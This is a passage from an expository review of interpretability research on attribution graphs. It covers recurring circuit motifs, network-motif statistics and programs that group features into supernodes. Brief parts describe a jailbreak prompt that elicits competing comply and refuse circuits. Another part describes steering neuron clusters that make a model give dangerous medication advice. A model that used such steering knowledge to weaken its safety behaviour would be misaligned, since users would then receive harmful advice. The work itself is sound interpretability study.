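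The "California" features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This swap is the strongest evidence in the table because it shows that the second lookup takes a state as input and returns its capital. The pattern resembles a chess template, with a fixed core and a slot for the state. But when the researchers put in places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features much more strongly to change the answer.

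A reader who treated the lookup as a black box would go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", and miss the step through Texas that the researchers were looking for.

Besides the two-hop lookup, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly, without passing through "Texas". One of the "Texas" features responds mainly to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question. Another feature becomes active when "Austin" is likely to come next but makes the model less likely to output it. Lindsey and colleagues have seen many features like this in late layers and suspect that they regulate confidence, but are not sure.

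Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using its own neurons instead of learned features. Small groups of neurons mapped the city to its state, and the researchers could change the answer by steering them. *ADAG* lists three models with very similar circuitry, and its program recovered much the same groups without human help.

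These are all versions of a single question about state capitals, so they don't show how often models use a two-hop lookup on other text. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier studies that found models don't always use one, even on questions that seem to need it. Patel and colleagues use a language model to give each attribution graph two scores from 1 to 10, one for hidden intermediate steps and one for parallel or competing routes. Scoring graphs from a random sample of prompts this way would give a first estimate of how common the two patterns are.

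### Several routes to one answer

The direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" is a parallel route, a pattern Lindsey and colleagues found on almost every prompt they investigated. When Claude 3.5 Haiku says which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route runs from features for Jordan to "basketball". Another starts from the word "sport" and promotes the names of sports in general, including basketball.

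Parallel routes through a model can handle different parts of a problem. When asked for 36 + 59, the model activates features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and these activate a feature for sums near 92. At the same time, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two sum features give 95. Routes can also compete. On a prompt designed to trick the model into explaining how to make a bomb, Lindsey and colleagues found one circuit for complying with the request and another for refusing it.

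Parallel routes are therefore very common, but a reader can learn little from the name about what they do. A technician who sees the word "rectifier" knows what a group of diodes is for, while "two resistors in parallel" only describes how the resistors are connected. A researcher who spots parallel routes still has to find out whether they support each other, divide the work or compete.

One piece of the addition circuit is closer to a standard part. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, the model must predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which requires adding a 9 and a 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature does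 the same job here as in ordinary arithmetic.

But the effect of such a feature can depend on what surrounds it. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". They also feed into features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour this second use, and the model correctly answers 27. Someone who had learned the addition features from simple sums might wrongly expect it to say 9.

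### Default responses

In the third common pattern, one group of features promotes a response by default and another group suppresses it when there is a reason to. This closely resembles a pull-up resistor in electronics, which keeps a wire at a high voltage until another component pulls it down.

Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model would not know. The model replied that it could find no record of him. Features that respond to the format of a conversation with an AI assistant activate "can't answer" features directly, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the "can't answer" features, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the unfamiliar-name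 features and the "can't answer" features, and the model says "basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

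The pattern also helped the researchers explain an error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. The default should have been "I don't know", so something may have suppressed it by mistake. The graph supported this explanation by showing that some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised the name. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

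Most of the evidence that this pattern recurs comes from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Lindsey and colleagues report several instances. Javier Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used a different method to find features for known and unknown names.

### How to count a motif

Lindsey and colleagues seldom say exactly how often they saw a pattern. One exception is that in about half the rhyming poems they investigated, features for a possible rhyme word were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. They got a satisfying explanation from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so when they call a pattern common, they mean common in the graphs they could read.

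Biologists have a stricter test. They count a pattern in a real network and compare the count with that in randomised versions of the same network. Ron Milo and colleagues introduced network motifs in 2002, and *Graph and Network Theory in Physics* (2013) gives the score as

*Z* = (*N* − *M*) / *S*,

where *N* is the number of times the pattern appears in the real network, *M* is its average number in the randomised networks, and *S* is the standard deviation of that number. To randomise a network, a program picks two links, A→B and C→D, and replaces them with A→D and C→B. Each node keeps the same number of links in and out. *Topological basis of signal integration in the transcriptional-regulatory network of the yeast* describes a study that made 100 randomised networks this way, with 100,000 swaps for each.

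The most famous motif is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. *Characterization of complex networks* lists this loop as a motif in electronic circuits and in networks of genes and of neurons. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the shortcuts in the Dallas graph have this shape.

A reduced version of that graph can serve as an example. It has six nodes and eight links:

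| From | To |
|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas; the output "Austin" |
| capital | say a capital |
| Texas | say Austin; the output "Austin" |
| say a capital | say Austin; the output "Austin" |
| say Austin | the output "Austin" |

The graph has three feedforward loops, which start at "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital" and all end at the output. Suppose we randomise the links but keep each node's number of links and its stage. "Dallas" and "capital" come first, then "Texas" and "say a capital", then "say Austin" and finally the output, and links can only go from an earlier stage to a later one. Only three graphs meet these conditions, including the original; two have three loops and one has two. The average is 2.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so *Z* = (3 − 2.67) / 0.47, or about 0.7, which means that three loops is close to what chance would produce.

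If links can point in any direction, there are 18 possible graphs. They average 1.94 loops with a standard deviation of 0.85, and *Z* rises to 1.2. The real graph now looks more unusual because many of the comparison graphs contain backward links, which no attribution graph could have. Six nodes are too few for either score to mean much, but the same problem can affect large graphs.

### Feedforward loops in 99 graphs

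Zambra, Maritan and Testolin used this kind of score on the trained connections of deep networks in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A program called circuit-motifs is available for attribution graphs. Neuronpedia (2026), a site where researchers share such graphs, credits the program to Michael J. Kenney.

In *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, Kenney analyses 99 graphs of 24 to 433 nodes, comparing each with 1,000 randomised versions. Feedforward loops were more common than expected in all 99 graphs, with an average *Z* of 25.7. Simple chains, in which A affects B and B affects C, were more common than expected in 97% of the graphs, with an average *Z* of 19.8.

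LessWrong, the forum where Kenney posted this, automatically rejected the post for relying on a language model. The scores are also doubtful because they conflict with the post's description of its method. Kenney writes that links in the randomised graphs always pointed from earlier layers to later ones. If so, no two nodes in the real or randomised graphs could have linked to each other in both directions, and patterns with two-way links would have had no *Z* score. Yet Kenney reports average scores between −15 and −17 for several of these patterns. The randomised graphs must have contained many two-way links, so they were probably closer to the looser comparison in the Dallas example, which makes feedforward loops look more unusual than they are.

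Even a reliable high score would not make the feedforward loop a useful motif for a reader, because the pattern is too common for spotting it to make a graph easier to take in. In a graph whose links all point forward, any three nodes that are all linked to one another form a feedforward loop. One of Kenney's graphs, for the question "How do I make a bomb?", has 69 nodes and 876 links. Placing that many forward links at random among 69 nodes would produce about 2,700 feedforward loops on average.

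The loops also reveal little about what a graph does. Kenney sorted the graphs into nine categories, such as arithmetic, code and safety, and found nearly the same mix of patterns in each. Graphs from the same category were no more alike than randomly chosen ones, though some individual patterns were stronger in some categories. When Kenney traced the strongest loops in the Dallas graph, they formed a sensible sequence, from the words of the prompt to "Austin" and then to a competition between "Austin" and capitals in general. But only the feature labels distinguished the stages, since the loops had the same shape at every stage.

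Shape might still help with the narrower task of detecting faulty reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for "structural fingerprints" that distinguish the graphs of faulty reasoning steps from those of sound ones. A program could use such a difference to flag errors even if people couldn't interpret it.

### Shared parts and shared jobs

Researchers can also look for recurrence by checking whether a model uses the same parts for different tasks. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2, an older language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by finding the name that appears only once. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that in a medium-sized GPT-2 this circuit shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects.

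They took the overlap as evidence that the tasks share computational steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) questions this kind of inference, because a head may be shared simply because every task needs it, much as a radio and a washing machine can both contain a rectifier without doing the same job. To separate the two explanations, the paper compares circuits for tasks with no obvious connection, such as addition and the reasoning benchmark ARC. Circuits made of large components overlapped even for these tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task. The 78% would be more informative if compared with the overlap between the sentence circuit and the circuit for an unrelated task.

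A shared head may also do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that carry information about which task a prompt calls for. When only the style of the prompt changed, an average of 73% of these heads stayed the same, and they produced the same outputs. But a head shared by two tasks often produced a different output in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) aims to test this more strictly by keeping the facts in the prompt fixed and changing only the task.

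Conversely, a model can do the same job with different parts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only ten were important enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The three graphs show the same overall process, but they mostly differ when compared feature by feature.

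*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. It traces how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each. The circuits varied widely from prompt to prompt but had a common core. The features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The core was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where it consisted largely of features for particular words, and weaker for reasoning. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a vocabulary of reasoning steps, because the most stable patterns are the ones a reader could most easily guess from the text.

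Small changes to a task can also add to a circuit without replacing it. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Jatin Nainani and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts about Mary and John and found that the model reused the circuit with some extra connections. The paper advises against assuming either that a circuit will carry over to a new setting or that it won't.

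### Patterns that depend on the unit

Technicians agree on what counts as a component, but interpretability researchers can choose between neurons, learned features and larger parts, and the choice affects which patterns they find. For example, attribution graphs of addition show features that work like entries in a table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Using other methods, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. In their part of a 2025 multi-organisation review of attribution graphs, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen explain that learned features can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces. Both descriptions of addition can predict the right answer, but a vocabulary based on one would lack the main pattern in the other.

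Pattern counts can differ even between two similar types of feature. Ameisen and colleagues' features can affect every later layer directly, while those in a simpler method each reproduce the output of a single layer. Kenney compared 21 pairs of graphs made with the two methods from the same prompts. Feedforward loops were the dominant pattern in all 21 graphs from the simpler method, but simple chains narrowly led in 13 of the 21 graphs from Ameisen and colleagues' method.

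Cammarata argues that single neurons mostly don't mix unrelated concepts. Until recently, most researchers thought they did, and so preferred learned features. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Many apparent mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from an old one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find these uses hard to connect.

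Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. A researcher who labelled the neuron only by its inputs would record two seemingly unrelated functions instead of one. Judged by its output, the neuron looks much like the union over cases from 2020.

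Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This helps when reading a single graph, where each neuron will usually have one meaning. It helps less with a vocabulary that has to work across many graphs, because a neuron could still have different roles on different prompts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also from Anthropic, describe neurons as contributing to several features depending on the context. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, but that some have several.

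Turner and colleagues also warn of misleading connections between learned features. Two features may be strongly linked in the model's weights even though the link does nothing useful and the features may never be active on the same text. A search for motifs in the weights would count such links as real. An attribution graph avoids many of them because it includes only features active on the prompt.

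The choice between neurons and features may matter less near the output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines attribution graphs made with nine publicly available sets of learned features and finds that many features are essentially single neurons. These features are common in late layers and rare in early ones. Patterns in the last steps before an answer, such as "say Austin", should therefore differ less between neuron graphs and feature graphs than patterns in the first steps.

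The two-hop lookup has passed this test, since Lindsey and colleagues found it in learned features and Arora and colleagues found it in neurons. But "neurons" can mean the neurons' own activity or the combined output of the layer they belong to. Arora and colleagues compared the two on a task in which the model has to match a verb to its subject, and circuits made from the neurons' activity were about 100 times smaller. With a better method of finding the important neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

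Larger models will probably need larger graphs of neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number it had to keep on each token rose about twentyfold.

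## Grouping the nodes of attribution graphs by hand and by machine

At first, researchers grouped the nodes of attribution graphs into supernodes by hand. By mid-2026, three teams had written programs that do most of the grouping, each with a different criterion for which nodes belong together.

### One graph by hand

Ameisen and colleagues show how a researcher annotates a graph with the prompt that their model completes with "DAG". There are roughly four steps:

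1. Prune the graph.
2. Label the remaining features. The easiest are in early layers, where a feature often responds to a particular word, and in late layers, where it often promotes one. Features in the middle take more work. The researcher reads the passages of text on which a feature is most active, looks at which words it promotes, and may check which other features it connects to.
3. Merge features that play the same part on this prompt, such as the three for "digital".
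4. Test the result in the model itself. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited either the "Digital" supernode or the "Analytics" one, the supernode for saying "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted.

In the free software described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a researcher can easily merge nodes into a supernode by holding down the G key and clicking on them. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* explains how to inhibit a whole supernode from the screen that shows the graph.

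Deciding what to merge is harder, because there is no fixed rule. Depending on what they wanted to show, Ameisen and colleagues merged features that were active in similar texts, promoted similar words, or had similar connections. Their supernode for Michael Jordan includes features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the basketball player. They tried several ways of clustering features automatically, but none produced all the groups they needed.

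With so much freedom, a researcher could choose groups to fit a preferred explanation. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications", and they guarded against this risk by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any inhibition. They also warn that some of these measurements have to agree with the graph because of how the test works, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

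All this takes one to two hours per graph. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on LessWrong, gives two hours for an experienced person and describes the grouping as intuition followed by trial and error. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person about a year of full-time work.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. It writes a short description of each feature from five passages that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, adds the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. It can leave a feature ungrouped. Its input doesn't include where a feature is in the network or what it connects to.

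Patel and colleagues compared the results with supernodes that people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They gave a language model two tests. In the feature test, it read a description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged there. In the text test, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated features in the supernode.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Feature test | Text test |
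|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By machine, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| By machine, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| By machine, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The machine scored much higher than people on the feature test, but the test favours the machine. It measures how well the descriptions in a group fit together, and the machine formed its groups from such descriptions, while people may have merged features because of their connections. The test also takes its wrong answers from features left out of every group. People left out hundreds, probably including some that would have fitted their own supernodes. The machine's score jumps when it sorts the whole graph, perhaps because fewer plausible wrong answers remain. On the text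 test, people and the machine scored about the same.

Patel and colleagues also ran the program on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the hidden step and half with a country. It produced a supernode for the right state or country for 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features for the state or country, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Doubling the activity of these supernodes made the correct answer more likely, and setting it to zero made it less likely. This is a good result, but the researchers knew which state or country to look for, and someone studying an unfamiliar graph would not.

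On arithmetic, the program's groups did not show the separate routes that models use for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum. Patel and colleagues ran the program on about 200 sums and got 1,885 supernodes. About 65% were named for something visible in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and 29% for saying some number. Only 12, fewer than 1%, had names that described a step in the calculation.

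Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group may reveal nothing important. For example, a group called "plus sign" can be coherent without revealing anything about how the model adds.

The descriptions are probably part of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues worked out what their addition features did by plotting each feature's activity across the range of two-digit sums. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 forms a regular pattern on such a plot. Five passages of ordinary text might show only that the feature is active near numbers, and a person given only those passages might do no better than the machine.

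The program may be most useful for choosing which graphs a person should study. Patel and colleagues used it to annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, for about five cents each. Another language model then rated how interesting the graphs were. The researchers looked at ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the prompt had not mentioned water, and when the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

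### Grouping by activity on related prompts

A feature's behaviour on a single prompt can be misleading. One feature in the Dallas graph is for saying "capital", but it is active there on the word "is", so a reader might mistake it for a feature about "is". Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and measure each feature's activity on all of them. On these prompts, the same feature is also active on "the" and "as", always shortly before the word "capital".

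Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a concept that several words express, responding broadly to a relationship, or promoting a word that comes next. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can look up which rule put a feature in its group, which wouldn't be possible if a language model had grouped the features by judgement.

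For the Dallas prompt, the program sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A hand-annotated graph had 21 features in five supernodes. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the program's groups, compared with 30% for the handmade groups.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For each of the other 49 states, they gave the model a prompt about a city in that state, weakened the features for that state, and strengthened those from the Dallas graph. If the groups are right, the model should answer "Austin".

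| Features strengthened | Model answered "Austin" | Average number of features strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Program's groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| The 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Groups made by hand, with their labels shuffled | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The last row is the most informative because it uses the same features as the second and shows that the labels mattered. In the first two rows, the person who annotated the graph did nearly as well with about four features as the program did with 96. The program covers more of the graph, which may help a reader who wants a complete account, but most of its extra features contributed little for this purpose.

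The method works less well on some subjects. When Birardi and Paulo tried to turn every state into every other, they succeeded with 72.8% of the pairs. The success rate was 77.8% for characters and their authors, 41.7% for products and company founders, and 18.9% for paintings and painters' first names. Random features almost never worked, except on products, where they worked 7.6% of the time.

These percentages are generous because they count a pair as a success if any of several attempts worked. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, and if those failed, they varied the strength. The best single combination for all the states reached 43.6%. It left out the groups for the city, and adding them lowered the figure to 31.5%.

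### Grouping by causes and effects

The third program works with neurons, which are harder to group by description. Patel and colleagues' own method placed only 21.6% of neurons in supernodes, compared with 60.2% of learned features. They suggest that many neurons have no clear meaning. But they kept about 150 neurons per graph and only about 45 features, so the neurons probably included more unimportant nodes than the features did.

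In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues group neurons by what feeds them and what they feed. For each neuron, their program calculates how much of its activity comes from each word of the prompt, and how much the neuron raises or lowers each of the likeliest answers. If *a* is how similar two neurons are in the first respect and *c* how similar they are in the second, their overall similarity is

similarity = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*),

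where negative values of *a* and *c* count as zero. If *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the formula gives only 0.18. Two neurons therefore have to be alike in both respects. The program averages the result over all the prompts on which both neurons matter, then divides the neurons into as many clusters as the researcher has asked for.

Arora and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at 64 for a set of questions about state capitals, and 25 of these clusters appeared in the Dallas graph. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" instead. Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, and only one other cluster brought it below 90%. Some of the remaining 22 may have overlapping effects, in which case switching them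 off one at a time would not reveal what they do. But many have labels for other states, such as "Hawaii Hilo", and are probably irrelevant to this question.

The program did better on arithmetic than Patel and colleagues' program, although the two used different models. From 10,000 sums it formed 256 clusters, including one for sums near 42 and one that was active when the sum was even. Switching off or doubling any single cluster did not change the model's answer to 18 + 24. But switching off the even-sum cluster put 41 and 43 among the five most likely answers, with probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%. The effect is tiny, but these are the mistakes one would expect if the cluster's label is right.

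The most practical test used a prompt in which the user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. The model sometimes responds with dangerous medical advice, and may recommend taking all five. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons into 20 clusters and measured how often the model gave harmful advice with a cluster switched off or doubled. With no clusters changed, it gave harmful advice 28% of the time.

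| Cluster's label | Harmful advice, switched off | Harmful advice, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters, with 13 and 23 neurons, had a large effect, and someone who read only the prompt might not have guessed that the word "ridiculous" mattered so much. The program had found groups of neurons that mattered, but the last two labels are misleading. If a cluster deflects the model towards safety, switching it off should produce more harmful advice, but the model gave none. Switching off the "unsafe" framing doubled the rate of harmful advice, when it should have lowered it.

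*ADAG* also compares labels written by an expert and by a language model for eight supernodes that people had made. A second language model used each label to predict the measurements it describes, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. For labels of what feeds into a supernode, the expert averaged .779 and the language model .774. For labels of its effect on the answer, the expert averaged .648 and the language model .812. The comparison favored the language model because it wrote 20 versions of each label and Arora and colleagues kept the one that scored best.

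### Like parts and unlike parts

Most supernodes join features with nearly the same meaning. The three features for "digital" are like three resistors in parallel, which a technician can treat as one resistor. This simplifies the diagram, but the result is still a single component. The regulator in a power supply, by contrast, groups three different parts only because they do one job together.

In the Dallas graph, the counterpart of a regulator might be a unit that finds a state's capital. It would contain the "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin" supernodes, and would take a state as input and give a city as output. Lindsey and colleagues describe this step in their text, but their diagram has a separate box for each supernode.

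Patel and colleagues rule out such a unit by instructing the language model to split any group that mixes different roles, and never to put features for a concept together with features for saying it. Birardi and Paulo's rules have much the same effect, since they group two features only if they share both a role and a name. These restrictions make sense because someone checking whether the model represented Texas before answering "Austin" would not want features for both in one group.

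Arora and colleagues' program comes closest to grouping as a technician does, because it ignores what a neuron responds to in other texts. Two neurons that usually respond to different subjects can share a cluster if they depend on the same words of the prompt and promote the same answers. The program can also group neurons from successive steps. A neuron for "Dallas" and a neuron for "Texas" both depend on the word "Dallas" and help produce "Austin", which may be why the program made one cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" where people had made two supernodes.

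But it still groups neurons by similar causes and effects, while the parts of a functional chunk may differ in both. It also separates neurons that push the answer in opposite directions. Ameisen and colleagues generally did the same when grouping by hand, because they wanted all the features in a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction. Yet some functional units need parts that oppose each other, such as the "can't answer" features and the "known answer" features that suppress them. A technician would treat a pull-up resistor and the transistor that pulls the wire down as one unit, but all three programs would normally separate the two sets of features.

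A second round of grouping might solve this. A program could treat supernodes as components and look for sets of them that are closely connected but have few links to the rest of the graph, just as reverse engineers group flip-flops into registers before they look for counters. The reader could then open a set to see the steps inside, as a technician opens a regulator to find the faulty part.

### How many items remain

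Grouping reduces the number of items in a graph less than the number of supernodes suggests, because most features stay outside the supernodes:

| Graph and grouping | Features | Supernodes | Features left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 graphs, by hand | about 585 | 6.6 | about 551 |
| 15 graphs, Patel and colleagues | about 585 | 8.3 | about 378 |
| Dallas graph, by hand | 1,182 | 5 | 1,161 |
| Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo | 1,182 | 8 | 724 |

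A reader who hides the leftover features has only five to eight items to look at and far fewer connections to follow. Eight supernodes form 28 pairs that might be linked, compared with 170,820 for 585 features. But the reader can no longer see what the leftover features do. In the Dallas graph, even the program's eight supernodes account for only about half of the influence on the answer.

These items are few, but they are not yet chunks, which a practised reader could fill in from memory. A reader who sees a supernode called "Texas" for the first time learns only its name. Finding out what one of Patel and colleagues' larger groups contains means reading about 26 descriptions on average. A supernode is more like the dashed box that a designer draws around the regulator in a circuit diagram, a piece of secondary notation that helps even someone who has never seen the circuit before.

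A supernode could become a chunk if it appeared in many graphs and the reader learned what it usually did. Patel and colleagues' program makes this difficult because it creates new groups and names for each graph. Arora and colleagues' program forms its clusters over a whole set of prompts, so a reader would see the same clusters in many graphs, at least for questions about capitals. Birardi and Paulo's four roles stayed the same across all four of their subjects. Four roles are a very small vocabulary, but a reader could learn them in minutes.

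### Measuring the reader

None of these scores measures whether a person understands a graph better with supernodes than without them. The feature and text tests check whether labels fit the members of a group, while the swaps and the experiments on medical advice show that a group affects the model's output. A group could pass either kind of test even if the reader still didn't understand how the model reached its answer.

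No published study seems to measure how well people read attribution graphs. *ADAG* comes closest, but its comparison with one expert tested how well the expert wrote labels. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how often their graphs explained a prompt, but they were judging their own work.

Researchers could run such a study by giving people the same graphs in four versions: without groups, with supernodes made by hand, with supernodes made by machine, and with bogus groups of the same sizes, like those that Egan and Schwartz used for schematics. The readers would predict how inhibiting certain features would change the model's answer, and the researchers could check the predictions by running the model. They would need to train the readers first, since Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface takes time to master. They could also include graphs for some sums and ask the readers how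 confident they were, to find out whether tidy groups such as "plus sign" make people think they understand a calculation when they don't.
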